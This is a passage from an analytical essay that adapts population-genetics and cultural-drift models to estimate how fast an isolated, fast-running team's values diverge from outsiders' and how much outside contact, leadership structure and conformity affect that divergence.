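It gives 2.2 generations for a team of ten with one outside adoption per generation, and more contact shortens the time.

The table converts these formulas into calendar time for a team that lives a hundred subjective years per calendar year.

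| Calendar time | View renewed yearly, no contact | View renewed yearly, one outside adoption per generation | View renewed once a decade, no contact | View renewed once a decade, one outside adoption per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 month | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

(Own calculations of F for a team of ten that starts as strangers, with everyone copying at once.)

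Contact at this rate makes little difference to either kind of view in the first week. Within a month it substantially reduces F for views that members renew yearly, but for views they renew once a decade, the benefit appears only later in the year. As a rough guide, the steady level poorly describes any mission shorter than the halfway time, which for this team is 8 days for the faster views and 80 days for the slower ones.

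An isolated team takes 3.4 generations to reach an F of 0.30, the level at which a team with one outside adoption per generation stays indefinitely. At a hundredfold speed-up, that is 12 days for views normally renewed yearly and about four months for views normally renewed once a decade (own calculations). A team that disbanded before then would diverge less, even in total isolation, than a permanent team that followed the rule.

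During this early period, a larger team diverges much more slowly. Blythe notes in *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift* that if the time needed grows in proportion to the number of speakers, a language change that takes a few days to become established in a small clique would need several hundred years to spread through a modest society. After a calendar year at a hundredfold speed-up, an isolated team of a hundred has an F of 0.10 on views that its members renew once a decade, while the team of ten has 0.29 on the same views even with one outside adoption per generation (own calculations). Team size stops affecting F only at the steady level, and on slow-changing values a larger team may finish its work long before reaching that level.

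## Does the rule hold for ideas as well as genes?

An animal has to move to another population to pass on its genes there, but an idea can travel by letter. The cultural equivalent of one migrant is therefore one member adopting an idea from an outsider. An article that changes three members' minds counts as three migrants, and a visitor doesn't count unless someone copies them.

Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, simulated two forms of contact between two populations of a thousand people. In "migration", people moved permanently to the other population and took their cultural variants with them. In "cultural exchange", everybody stayed at home but could also copy some outsiders. Small amounts of either made the populations more diverse, and further increases added less diversity.

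Exchange is the better model of a fast team because the team's contacts remain outside it. If the members of a team of ten treat one outsider like an eleventh member, the outsider supplies one-eleventh of what they copy, or about 0.9 outside adoptions per generation. In a team of a thousand, each member copies the outsider far less often, but there are more members, so the total is 0.999. One outsider treated as a member therefore provides about one outside adoption per generation in a team of any size. If a different outsider fills this role each generation, F in the team of ten settles at 0.35 (own calculations).

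Adoptions are hard to count because people's accounts of whom they learned from depend on how the question is asked. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, describe interviews about spear hunting among the Chabu of Ethiopia. When a researcher asked 50 men how they had learned, 80 per cent mentioned their father. When 28 adolescents said whom they preferred to hunt with, 14 per cent mentioned their father and 42 per cent mentioned other adults. A team's account of its outside influences may be just as unreliable.

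### Cultural drift and the paths of copying

The mathematical study of drift in ideas goes back to *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman (1981). They took the standard genetic model, in which each new generation draws its parents at random, and replaced the parents with "cultural parents", the people someone learns from.

People can inherit culture from non-relatives. *Semes and Genes in Africa* (Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino, 2002) describes the main paths that ideas can take. Vertical transmission is from parent to child. Horizontal transmission is between unrelated people, usually of the same generation, and is called oblique if it crosses generations. In one-to-many transmission, a teacher, a leader or a television programme reaches a large audience. This path was rare in the past and can change a culture quickly.

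For drift, family ties matter less than how unequally people share influence. *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models* (Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman, 2011) models a group in which one person at a time dies and is replaced by a newborn who learns from someone in the group. A neutral variant is equally likely to spread whether newborns copy their parents or random members, as long as all members have the same number of children on average. The results change greatly if everyone copies one teacher. A fast team has no children, so its members can only copy their peers or a shared teacher, and its drift depends on how influence is distributed among them.

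Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, argue that researchers should build models of chance specifically for culture instead of taking them from genetics. They point out that the field has not agreed on a standard random process. The choice of process affects the rule because, with one outside adoption per generation, F is about one third if everyone copies at once and one half if people copy one at a time.

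The evidence that people ever copy neutrally is also mixed. According to Billiard and Alvergne's review, Neiman found that the variety of decoration on ancient pottery from southern Illinois was mainly due to drift. Bentley and colleagues thought the same of pottery made in western Germany between 5300 and 4850 BC. But Shennan and Wilkinson applied different statistics to the same German sample and concluded that potters had come to prefer novel designs. A later test by Kandler and Shennan also rejected neutral copying. If neutral copying is doubtful even for pottery decoration, it is even less likely for moral views, so a neutral formula can only be a baseline for them.

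### A formula for culture

The closest cultural counterpart of the genetic rule comes from Yeaman, Bshary and Lehmann (2011), in *The effect of innovation and sex-specific migration on neutral cultural differentiation*. They modelled a very large number of equal groups. In each generation, the young try to copy a trait from someone in their group, those who fail may invent it for themselves, and some then move to another group. F depends on four quantities:

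- β, the social-learning rate, is the chance that a learner acquires the trait from someone who has it.
- μ, the innovation rate, is the chance that a learner who has not acquired the trait invents it.
- m is the migration rate.
- p is the chance that two members of a group copied the same person.

Two members can owe their trait to a shared source inside the group only if both copied successfully, neither invented it and neither came from elsewhere. The probability of all this is

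A = β²(1 − μ)²(1 − m)²

Given that it happened, they copied the same person with probability p. Otherwise they copied two different people, who share a source with the probability F that applied one generation earlier. At the steady level,

F = A[p + (1 − p)F]

and solving for F gives Yeaman and colleagues' formula:

F = Ap / [1 − A(1 − p)]

If copying is perfect (β = 1) and nobody invents anything (μ = 0), A is simply (1 − m)². If everyone in a group of N is also equally likely to be copied, p is 1/N, and the formula becomes

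F = (1 − m)² / [N − (N − 1)(1 − m)²]

This is exactly the formula for genes that each individual carries in a single copy. It gives the same F of 0.30 for a team of ten with one outside adoption per generation, so the rule also holds for ideas under these conditions.

Yeaman and colleagues simulated ten groups of sixty individuals for a thousand generations, and the results agreed well with the formula. Using as few as three groups did not change the pattern substantially. The conditions about copying and influence matter much more than the number of groups, and real teams seldom meet them.

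### Why invention lowers F

Innovation and migration both lower F, as in the genetic formula. Yeaman and colleagues found very little difference between groups when members invented much more often than they migrated, but this doesn't mean an inventive team needs less outside contact.

The reason is clearer in their second version of the model, where every individual holds one of k possible answers and switches to another at random with probability ν per generation. The term 1 − νk/(k − 1) replaces β(1 − μ) in the formula. A team of ten with only one outside adoption every ten generations has an F of 0.83 if nobody switches answers at random. If an average of one member per generation does, F falls to 0.28 with a very large number of possible answers and to 0.14 with only two (own calculations).

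When there are only two possible answers, anyone who switches must pick one that people in other teams already hold, so isolated teams come to resemble each other by repeatedly inventing the same things. When there are very many, each new answer is probably unique. Teammates then agree less, so more of the total variation lies within teams and F falls, even though the teams have no more in common than before.

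A low F is especially misleading for a fast team because the mainland hardly invents anything during the team's lifetime. Yeaman and colleagues' groups all invent at the same rate and so share the same long-run average. In a contrasting example, 90 per cent of a nearly stationary mainland approves of some practice. A team of ten has one outside adoption per generation, and one in ten of the members who copy a teammate then switches at random to the opposite view. Because most members start out approving, these switches turn more approvers into disapprovers than the reverse, and average approval in the team settles at 64 per cent. Yet the formula gives an F of only 0.10, which looks better than the 0.30 for a team that invents nothing (own calculations).

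Failed copying also lowers F. In a team of ten with one outside adoption per generation, F falls from 0.30 to 0.16 if members fail to pick up a practice one time in ten. But if people also reinvent the practice only once in a thousand opportunities, just 1 per cent of the whole population ends up with it (own calculations), so the groups are alike mainly because almost everyone has lost the practice.

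### Newcomers whom nobody copies

Yeaman and colleagues were mainly interested in monkeys and apes, in which one sex often leaves its home group while the other stays. Male vervet monkeys move between groups while females stay, and field experiments suggest that group members pay more attention to the females. Neighbouring groups are genetically very similar but behave quite differently. Yeaman and colleagues consider this consistent with learning from females, though they cannot rule out some effect of selection.

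If everyone copies only those who never leave, the migration rate disappears from the formula for two members who both stay:

F(stayers) = β²(1 − μ)²p / [1 − β²(1 − μ)²(1 − p)]

Migration still lowers F for other pairs. Their F equals the value for two stayers multiplied by 1 − m if one member belongs to the migrating sex, or by (1 − m)² if both do. Newcomers therefore make a group look more mixed without changing what its permanent members think.

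A team could create the same situation with a visitors' programme. Suppose a team of ten has five permanent members and five rotating posts, and new outsiders fill half of the rotating posts in each generation. That brings in 2.5 people per generation, more than twice the number the rule requires.

| Share of copying that is from the permanent members | F between two permanent members | Average F for the whole team |
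|---|---|---|
| 50% (everyone copied equally) | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.56 |

(Own calculations from Yeaman and colleagues' equations, with perfect copying and no invention.)

When nobody copies the people in rotating posts, the permanent members become unanimous by chance and stay that way, as they would in complete isolation. The whole team's F is only 0.56 because it includes newcomers who still hold the views they arrived with. Giving the rotating posts even a tenth of the influence lowers F between permanent members to 0.63. The number of people passing through is the same in all three rows.

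### When one person is copied most

The quantity p applies to any distribution of influence. Suppose that in a team of ten, members copy the leader half the time and the other nine equally the rest of the time. The chance that two members both copy the leader is 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25. Each of the other nine is copied 1/18 of the time, so the chance that two members both copy the same one of them is 9 × (1/18)², or about 0.03. Adding the two chances gives a p of 0.28, compared with 0.10 in a team of equals. The effective N is 1/p, or 3.6.

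When a tenth of its copying is from outsiders, this team has an F of 0.54 instead of 0.30. It would have to do 22 per cent of its copying from outsiders to bring F back down to 0.30. Such a leader has a stronger effect in larger groups.

| Group size | F at one outside adoption per generation, equals | F at one outside adoption per generation, leader supplies half | Outside adoptions needed for an F of 0.30, equals | Outside adoptions needed for an F of 0.30, leader supplies half |
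|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 205 |

(Own calculations from Yeaman and colleagues' formula, with perfect copying and no invention.)

Among equals, the number of outside adoptions needed is about the same for every group size. With a leader, roughly a fifth of copying must be from outsiders whatever the group's size, so the number needed grows with the group. Size cancelled out in the original rule because larger groups drift more slowly and so need a smaller share of outsiders. But a group that gets half its views from one person has an effective N of about four however many members it has, so being larger doesn't slow its drift.

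In the extreme case, everyone who copies an insider copies the same person, so p is 1 and F is (1 − m)². If a quarter of copying is from outsiders, F is 0.56. Lowering F to 0.30 requires 45 per cent of copying to be from outsiders (own calculations). Yeaman and colleagues also found that when members were very likely to have copied the same person, groups differed greatly despite high migration.

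In other models too, headcount matters little when few people are copied. Deffner and colleagues show that if only R people are copied in each generation, the effective N is R, so it is 1 when everyone copies the same person. In Aoki and colleagues' model, one teacher instructs every newborn until the teacher dies and a random survivor takes over. The effective N is then about 2.26 for a group of any size. It is higher than 1 because the group always includes people who learned from earlier teachers.

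Influence can be unequal even without an official leader. In Deffner and colleagues' simulations, networks with a few very well-connected people had a lower effective N than their headcount. Networks of local clusters, in which people mostly copied their neighbours, had a higher effective N because people shared influence more evenly. Deffner and colleagues also stress that each trait has its own effective N. A team could follow one member on ethics and another on engineering, and have no dominant person on taste.

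F also depends heavily on who makes the outside adoptions. In the team of ten where the leader supplies half of all copying, with the total still at one outside adoption per generation, F is 0.29 if the leader makes every outside adoption and the others copy only insiders. It is 0.59 if the other nine make them all and the leader copies only insiders (own calculations). A leader who listens to outsiders can therefore offset the drift that their own influence causes.

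Aoki and colleagues' model gives a similar result for a single new idea, whether someone invents it or brings it in from outside. In a group of ten with one teacher, an idea has a 55 per cent chance of eventually spreading to everyone if the teacher adopts it first and a 5 per cent chance if anyone else does, compared with 10 per cent in a group of equals (own calculations from their formulas). If all ten are equally likely to introduce new ideas, the average chance is still 10 per cent, so having a teacher doesn't change how often new ideas spread to everyone. Most of those that do, however, will have come through the teacher. Aoki and colleagues suggest that teachers may have more outside contacts than other people, which would raise the overall rate.

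### Contacts who never change their minds

Physicists arrived at the same rule while studying elections. In the basic voter model, everyone eventually agrees, but real electorates don't. Mobilia and colleagues note that winners of American presidential elections have received about 48 to 61 per cent of the vote, excluding elections with strong third candidates. They therefore added zealots, voters who never change their opinion, to the model, without citing Wright.

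Their formula turns out to be Wright's in different notation. With Z zealots on each side and a large population, the probability that a share x of voters holds one opinion is proportional to

[x(1 − x)]^(Z − 1)

The voter model with Z zealots for each opinion has the same distribution as Wright's model with an evenly split mainland, except that Z replaces Nm, the number of outside adoptions per generation. With one zealot per opinion, the distribution is flat, meaning every split of opinion is equally likely. Voters change their minds one at a time, which doubles drift, so a flat distribution requires two outside adoptions per generation instead of one, and one zealot on each side supplies about that many.

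The number of voters cancels out of the calculation for the same reason the number of animals does. In Mobilia and colleagues' simulations of a thousand voters, a few zealots were enough to prevent lasting agreement.

If we treat a team's outside contacts as zealots, we can also use the model to estimate how long a balanced split is likely to last. Mobilia and colleagues expect the time it takes for an even split to shift by a given amount to grow exponentially with the number of zealots. In a team of ten that starts evenly split, the average wait until everyone first agrees is 5.8 rounds of copying without zealots, 9 with one zealot on each side and 24 with five on each side. If members renew a view once per subjective year, a team running a hundred times faster completes 24 rounds in about three months (own calculations). Events that would be rare in an ordinary group's lifetime can therefore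 happen several times in a fast team's first calendar year.

Mobilia and colleagues' formula assumes that every voter can copy every zealot, but a real outside contact may reach only some members of a team. When they placed voters on a grid, where each could copy only immediate neighbours, two opposing zealots had much less effect if they stood side by side. The other voters then tended towards near-unanimity, as if the zealots had largely cancelled each other out. Two outside advisers who speak only to the same team member might likewise have less effect than two who speak to different members.

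The formula above also assumes equal numbers of zealots on each side. If the numbers are unequal, the average opinion among the other voters matches the split among the zealots. If four of a team's five contacts approve of something, the team will on average be 80 per cent in favour, even if the mainland is evenly divided.

This is a serious problem for any team with only a few contacts. The genetic rule assumes that each migrant is a new random draw from the mainland, but a team may talk to the same few people for as long as it exists. At a hundredfold speed-up, an outsider who reconsiders a question once every ten calendar years does so once every thousand of the team's subjective years, so to the team they are practically a zealot. On a question that divides the mainland evenly, two such contacts agree with each other half the time. When they do, nobody brings in the opposite view, and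 the team eventually becomes unanimous and stays so.

We can add fixed outside contacts to the calculation of F. Two members' views may share a source inside the team, or come from the same outsider by separate routes. If the team has C contacts, each equally likely to be copied, two views that trace back to outsiders by separate routes come from the same contact with probability 1/C.

| Number of fixed contacts | F in a team of ten, a tenth of copying from contacts | F if all copying is from contacts |
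|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

(Own calculations, for contacts picked at random from the mainland who never change their views.)

The last column gives the lowest F that a team can reach by listening more to the same people. Choosing new contacts is not bound by this limit, and it can lower F about as much as doubling the copying from existing contacts. If a team with five fixed contacts increases its copying from them from 10 to 20 per cent of all its copying, F falls from 0.44 to 0.32. If it stays at 10 per cent but picks five new contacts at random each generation, F falls to 0.31 (own calculations).

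## What if the team's situation favours different values?

The calculations so far assume that no answer has an advantage over any other. A steady push in one direction is harder to offset than drift because its effects add up instead of partly cancelling out. It is also as strong in a large group as in a small one, so both need the same share of outside contact to resist it.

*Gene Flow and the Geographic Structure of Natural Populations* (Slatkin, 1987) gives the genetic rule for this case. When selection favours different variants in different places, local differences persist if the favoured variant's advantage, s, is greater than m, the fraction of the population who are immigrants. Persistence therefore depends on the immigrants' share of the population and no longer on their number.

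### How strong does the push have to be?

Suppose that reading each other's private notes makes the team's work easier, so members prefer to copy teammates who approve of it, and that nobody on the mainland approves. With an advantage of s = 0.05, a member choosing whom to copy is 5 per cent more likely to pick any given approver than any given disapprover. In an evenly split team, this raises the chance of copying an approver from 50 to 51.2 per cent.

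If x is the share of the team that approves, the push adds about sx(1 − x) to it in each generation. This is largest when the team is evenly split and falls to zero when everyone agrees. Contact removes mx, because a fraction m of the team copies outsiders, who all disapprove. The two are equal when s(1 − x) = m, which gives

x = 1 − m/s

The model behind this formula goes back to Haldane in 1930. Bürger and Akerman (2011) derive the same result in *The effects of linkage and gene flow on local adaptation* and note that their model also covers organisms with one copy of each gene, the case that resembles ideas. If m is at least as large as s, the local variant disappears, which geneticists call swamping.

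In a team of ten, one outside adoption per generation makes m 0.1, which is twice approval's local advantage of 0.05, so outside contact outweighs that advantage. Even if all ten members approve at first, expected approval falls below half in eight generations, compared with seven if approval had no advantage. In a group of a thousand, the same contact makes m only 0.001, and approval settles near 98 per cent (own calculations, ignoring drift).

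| Group size | Contact share at one outside adoption per generation | Members who keep the local view | Outside adoptions per generation needed to swamp it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 80% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 98% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 500 |

(Own calculations from the formula, for an advantage of 0.05.)

By the one-migrant rule, all four groups are equally well connected, but only the smallest has enough contact to resist the push. It is protected by its higher contact share, not by its size. A team of ten with one outside adoption every ten generations would have a contact share of 0.01, and the formula would give the same 80 per cent as for a group of a hundred.

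When a group's situation strongly favours a trait, the trait can survive a great deal of contact with outsiders. LibreTexts' *The Interaction of Selection, Mutation, and Migration* describes sweet vernal grass growing on and around a zinc mine in Wales. The plants on the mine waste tolerate zinc and those in the neighbouring meadows generally do not, although seed and pollen must cross between them. Zinc kills intolerant plants, so tolerance is an enormous advantage on the waste. A team might likewise keep a practice it needs to do its job, despite outside opinion.

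### Push and chance together

In a very small team, chance can outweigh a weak advantage for different values. According to *Evolution of polygenic traits under global vs local adaptation* (Yeaman, 2022), selection dominates drift only if the advantage is greater than 1/(4N), where N is the effective size. If each member carries one copy of a value, rather than two as with genes, the threshold becomes 1/(2N). This is 0.05 for a team of ten equally influential members and 0.17 for a team with an effective size of three (own calculations). A 5 per cent advantage is therefore only just strong enough to matter in the team of ten.

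Most disputed values have some supporters on the mainland, so contact cannot remove them entirely. *The effect of linkage on establishment and survival of locally beneficial mutations* extends the model to a mainland where a locally favoured variant has a constant share. If the mainland is evenly split and a group has one outside adoption per generation, every level of approval is equally likely when neither variant has a local advantage. With an advantage s, the probability of each approval share x becomes proportional to e^(2Nsx), where N is the group's size. An advantage of 0.05 raises average approval from 50 to 58 per cent in a team of ten, and to 99 per cent in a group of a thousand (own calculations from the large-group approximation).

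This does not show up in F. Across many groups of a thousand with the same push, F is about 0.01, compared with 0.33 without a push (own calculation). The groups are nearly identical to one another because they have all moved to the same place, far from the mainland. Detecting a push requires comparing the groups' average with the mainland's.

### Values that vary by degree

Many values are a matter of more or less. Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how much weight the interests of future generations should have, and the mainland's average is 50. Each generation, the team's circumstances raise its average by b points, while members give outsiders' opinions a weight of m when forming their own. If the gap between the averages is D, contact reduces it to (1 − m)D and the push then adds b. The gap stops changing when

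D = (1 − m)D + b, so D = b/m

If the team's situation pushes its values up by half a point per generation and its contact share is 0.1, the team settles 5 points above the mainland. It covers 90 per cent of that distance in 22 generations. That is about 80 calendar days if a generation lasts one subjective year and the team runs a hundred times faster than the mainland. A group of a hundred with one outside adoption per generation has a contact share of 0.01 and would settle 50 points away, at the end of the scale (own derivation and calculations).

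Hendry, Day and Taylor (2001) obtain the equivalent result for bodily traits such as size in *Population mixing and the adaptive divergence of quantitative traits in discrete populations*. The gap is slightly smaller, at (1/m − 1) times the push, if selection acts before mixing rather than after. They stress that the divergence of such traits depends directly on m, not on the number of migrants.

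For values that vary by degree, no level of outside contact completely removes the gap created by the push from the team's situation. Halving the gap requires giving outside opinion twice the weight. If the push is half a point and the largest tolerable gap is 2 points, the team needs to give outside opinion a weight of 25 per cent.

Assuming a constant push is pessimistic, because a team may have no reason to move further once its values suit its circumstances. Hendry and colleagues also model a push that weakens as a population approaches its local optimum. If the push closes a fraction k of the remaining distance in each generation, the population settles at k/(k + m − km) of the way from the mainland to the optimum. With k and m both at 0.1, a team settles 53 per cent of the way to the optimum. With k still at 0.1, a group of a thousand with one outside adoption per generation (m = 0.001)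 settles 99 per cent of the way (own calculations).

Hendry and colleagues tested their model on water snakes in Lake Erie, where island snakes differ from mainland ones in colour pattern. The model predicted the right direction of difference for all four traits, but the predicted sizes depended heavily on the assumed contact share. With a share of 0.1, it almost exactly matched the observed difference in the number of blotches on the back and sides, but it predicted a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in belly pigmentation when the actual difference was 5.2. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a population's change better than its size, and the push on a team's values would be harder to measure than selection on snakes.

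### Where would a push come from?

A team's work is one likely source of different values. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) compared two Chinese state farms 56 kilometres apart, one growing rice and the other wheat. The government had assigned people to the farms with little regard for their background or preference. Rice needs shared irrigation and about twice as much labour as wheat, so rice farmers depend more on their neighbours. Among 234 farmers, those on the rice farm favoured friends over strangers more strongly, tended to group objects by relationship instead of category, and drew themselves smaller relative to their families. These effects were small, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.18, and there was no significant difference in how large people drew themselves relative to their friends.

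The farms date from the 1950s, so these differences may have formed within a single generation. But the comparison covers only two farms, so something other than the crop could have caused the differences.

The rice farm also rotated about a third of its farmers to other crops each year because water was short. The farm a farmer belonged to predicted the results, but the crop they had grown that year did not predict any of them. Talhelm and Dong suggest that people pick up such habits from the norms of the community. If so, giving individual team members a break from the work would do little to weaken the work's influence on their values.

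Rewards can also sustain a team's distinct norms. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* models a group of cooperators with a steady flow of newcomers from a large population of non-cooperators. Members tend to switch to whichever behaviour has the higher payoff, and cooperators punish those who don't cooperate. If this tendency to switch is strong enough, the group remains cooperative despite the newcomers. With the costs used in the main simulations, cooperation has the higher payoff only while more than half the group cooperates. The pressure to cooperate therefore depends on how many members already do, much as it does when people simply follow the majority. By promoting people for secrecy or speed, a team could likewise sustain a norm that would fail elsewhere.

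Living conditions could shape a team's values as much as its work does, particularly if its members are emulated minds, which might be copied, paused or run at different speeds. The economist Robin Hanson has written at length about the pressures such minds would face. People who expect to be copied may come to think differently about death, privacy or fairness even if no one argues for a change.

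### Values that support one another

A strong push towards a general outlook may be weak on each separate opinion. Yeaman makes this point about traits that depend on many genes, where selection on the whole trait can be stronger than migration while selection on each gene is weaker. If an outlook has an advantage of 0.5 but consists of ten independent opinions, each may have an advantage of only 0.05. A contact share of 0.1 would then swamp each opinion's advantage.

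The result is very different if people adopt the opinions together. Bürger and Akerman show that when two variants are always passed on together, their advantages add up, and the pair persists at a frequency of 1 − m/(s₁ + s₂). If the same applies to ten opinions with an advantage of 0.05 each, all ten persist together in 80 per cent of the team at the same contact share of 0.1 (own calculation, assuming outsiders hold none of the ten).

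Full packages are an extreme case, but looser connections also help. Bürger and Akerman found that a new variant with an advantage well below the immigration rate can spread if it is linked closely enough to an established local variant. A team that already differs from the mainland on one value may therefore find it easier to adopt others that go with it.

This resistance can also fail suddenly. In *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations*, when selection favours many local variants at once, the variants decline only slightly as migration increases, then collapse once it passes a critical level. If a team's outlook behaved similarly, a modest increase in contact might appear to have no effect, even though a somewhat larger one would keep the team's culture from diverging.

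### Ideas that outsiders don't have

A team that lives through a century in a year will invent practices that nobody outside has tried. If outsiders have a competing practice, contact makes it harder for the new one to take hold. According to *The consequences of gene flow for local adaptation and differentiation* (2013), a new local variant can establish itself only if its advantage exceeds a threshold that rises with immigration. *The effect of linkage on establishment and survival of locally beneficial mutations* points out that even an established variant eventually dies out by chance in a finite group, because migration keeps bringing in the competing variant and never the new one. In a large group where the new variant has a strong advantage, this could take longer than any mission would last.

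Some inventions have no outside competitor. For example, a team of emulated minds might develop a norm about how copies of one person should share a reputation, which ordinary people have never had to consider. If outsiders have no view on this, members cannot adopt one from them, so the contact share on the question is zero however often the team talks to outsiders. Contact then does nothing to counter drift or any push until someone outside forms an opinion (own reasoning from the definition of the contact share).

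In a team of ten, one member's invention has a 10 per cent chance of spreading to everyone if it has no advantage, and a 15 per cent chance if its advantage is 0.05. In a group of a thousand, the same advantage raises the chance from 0.1 to 9.5 per cent (own calculations from the standard formula for a new variant). A small team's original norms would therefore depend much more on luck than a large group's would. One remedy is to put the team's new questions to outsiders early, so that members have independent answers to adopt.

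### Should a team be kept from changing its mind for good reasons?

Suppose the team spends decades studying the ethics of animal experiments and concludes that nearly all of them should stop. The formulas treat this like any other push toward different values, because they include how often people adopt a view but not why.

There is a good case for letting such a change stand. People set up a research team to learn things they don't already know, so it would be odd to reject its conclusions only because they are new. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that values are naturally changeable and that only some changes are legitimate. On that view, AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and blocking legitimate ones. Enough outside contact to hold a team's average values in place would block legitimate changes along with illegitimate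 ones.

The case for caution is that members may be unable to tell whether good reasoning or pressure from their situation changed their values. Ten people who have talked mostly to each other for decades can share a mistaken premise, and they may find an argument more convincing when its conclusion makes their work easier. Even if they are right, that doesn't entitle them to act on their conclusion on everyone else's behalf.

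Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggested that advanced AI should follow an idealised version of what humanity wants. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes this as what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster" and "had grown up farther together", and the proposal relies on the desires that converge. A fast team meets the first two conditions better than anyone else, but its members have grown up apart from the rest of humanity. By this standard, their conclusion would carry weight if other people would also reach it after the same amount of thought.

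Yeaman draws a similar distinction in genetics between local adaptation, where a variant is better only in some places, and global adaptation, where it is better everywhere. Migration hinders local adaptation but helps spread variants that are better everywhere. Likewise, if an argument is good regardless of the team's circumstances, it should also persuade outsiders who hear it, and contact will then spread the new view instead of suppressing it.

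How outsiders react is still an imperfect test. They may accept a bad argument because the team is well regarded, or reject a good one because they dislike its conclusion. They also have much less time to think. Only ten weeks would pass for them while the team spent twenty subjective years developing an argument.

A second test would be to run several teams that have no contact with each other. Drift would take them in different directions, so agreement would be evidence of more than chance. If the teams also worked under different conditions and incentives, their agreement would be harder to attribute to circumstances, though they could still have all started with the same mistake (own reasoning).

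Under both tests, the team can still change its mind, but outsiders have a reason to treat its new values as proposals until they have had time to examine the arguments.

### When the mainland moves instead

If outsiders also copy the team, their views move towards the team's. Hendry and colleagues' formula for the gap between two populations divides the difference in push by the sum of the contact shares in both directions. The gap is therefore the same when the team and outsiders each give the other a weight of 0.05 as when the team gives outsiders a weight of 0.1 and they give it none.

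In the first case, however, the mainland also moves. With a push of half a point per generation on the team alone, the gap settles at 5 points, but both averages keep rising by a quarter of a point per generation. After a hundred generations, the mainland has moved more than 20 points from where it started (own calculation).

Outsiders would have to change their minds at the team's pace to adopt its values within a calendar year. If they give the team's values a weight of 5 per cent once a year, their own values move by only about 0.5 points while the team completes a hundred generations (own calculation). A fast team could have a larger effect if its work spread through something that millions of people use every day. To notice such a shift, an observer would need a record of outsiders' views from before the team began.

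When two groups favour different variants, two-way contact can leave both variants present in each group. *Model 7* simulates two equal groups that favour opposite variants, with the advantage and the migration rate both set at 0.1. About 70 per cent of each group end up with the variant their group favours, and about 30 per cent with the other. In the one-way model, the local variant would disappear at the same settings. It survives here partly because some members of the other group also hold it and bring it back, and partly because half of the simulated migrants return to their own group.

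*A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) proves that two populations with constant advantages of this kind always approach the same balance, whatever mix they start with, as long as both variants are present at the start. A team that had diverged during years of isolation would therefore return to that balance once contact resumed, if its members copied outsiders as readily as before.

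When several values are at stake, the balance of influence can decide whose outlook survives. In *The consequences of gene flow for local adaptation and differentiation*, strong and roughly equal migration leads both populations to adopt a generalist type, which combines one variant suited to each place. If migration is much stronger in one direction, one population's specialist type takes over both. Similarly, the outlook of a team with only ten members could take over if the whole world relied on its work.

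## How does conformity change the answer?

Conformist bias favours whichever answer is already more common in the group, so unlike a directional bias, it can work for or against the mainland. It helps keep the team aligned with outsiders while most members agree with them, but preserves the disagreement once most members disagree.

### Copying the majority

The standard model of conformity is from Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Each member consults three people picked at random from the group and adopts their view if all three agree. If they split two to one, the member adopts the majority's view with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of the bias toward conformity. An unbiased member (D = 0) sides with the majority two times in three, and a member with D = 1 always does.

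If a share p of the group approves of something, a two-to-one split in favour has probability 3p²(1 − p), and a two-to-one split against has probability 3p(1 − p)². Conformity adds D/3 to approval's chances in the first case and subtracts D/3 in the second. *Model 5*, from the same tutorial as *Model 1*, combines these into

p(next) = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose seven of a team's ten members approve of reading each other's private notes. Without conformity, expected approval in the next generation is still 70 per cent. It rises to 71.7 per cent if the strength of conformity, D, is 0.2, and to 78.4 per cent if D is 1 (own calculations). With conformity, approval stops changing only at 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and the even split is unstable because any small majority grows.

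Weak conformity has little effect in a small team but a large effect in a big group. In an isolated team of ten, a minority of three eventually converts the rest 30 per cent of the time without conformity, and about 25 per cent of the time with weak conformity (D = 0.2). With the same conformity, a minority of thirty in a group of a hundred succeeds only 4 per cent of the time, and a minority of three hundred in a group of a thousand almost never does (own calculations from the large-group approximation, with everyone copying at once).

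On questions that divide the mainland evenly, however, conformity increases divergence. With one outside adoption per generation and no bias, every level of approval in the group is equally likely. Conformity multiplies the probability of each approval share x by e^(−2NDx(1 − x)), which makes even splits rarer. At D = 0.2, an even split in a team of ten is 37 per cent as likely as near-unanimity. In a group of a hundred, it is only about 1/22,000 as likely (own calculations), so the group almost always takes one side.

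Averaging over many runs hides this shift. *Model 5* simulates a thousand full conformists who start evenly split, and in each run one view or the other takes over. Average approval across runs still stays near 50 per cent, just as it does without conformity.

### How much contact undoes a switch?

Now suppose that everyone on the mainland disapproves of reading private notes, but the whole team has come to approve. In each generation, a fraction m of the team copies outsiders, and the rest copy teammates with a conformist bias. If x is the share who approve, then

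x(next) = (1 − m)[x + Dx(1 − x)(2x − 1)]

Approval holds steady when

m/(1 − m) = D(1 − x)(2x − 1)

The right-hand side measures how strongly conformity counteracts outside views. It peaks at D/8, when 75 per cent of the team approves. If m/(1 − m) is larger than D/8, conformity cannot make up for the losses and the local view disappears. When m is small, m/(1 − m) is close to m, so the local view survives only if m is below about D/8 (own derivation from Boyd and Richerson's rule).

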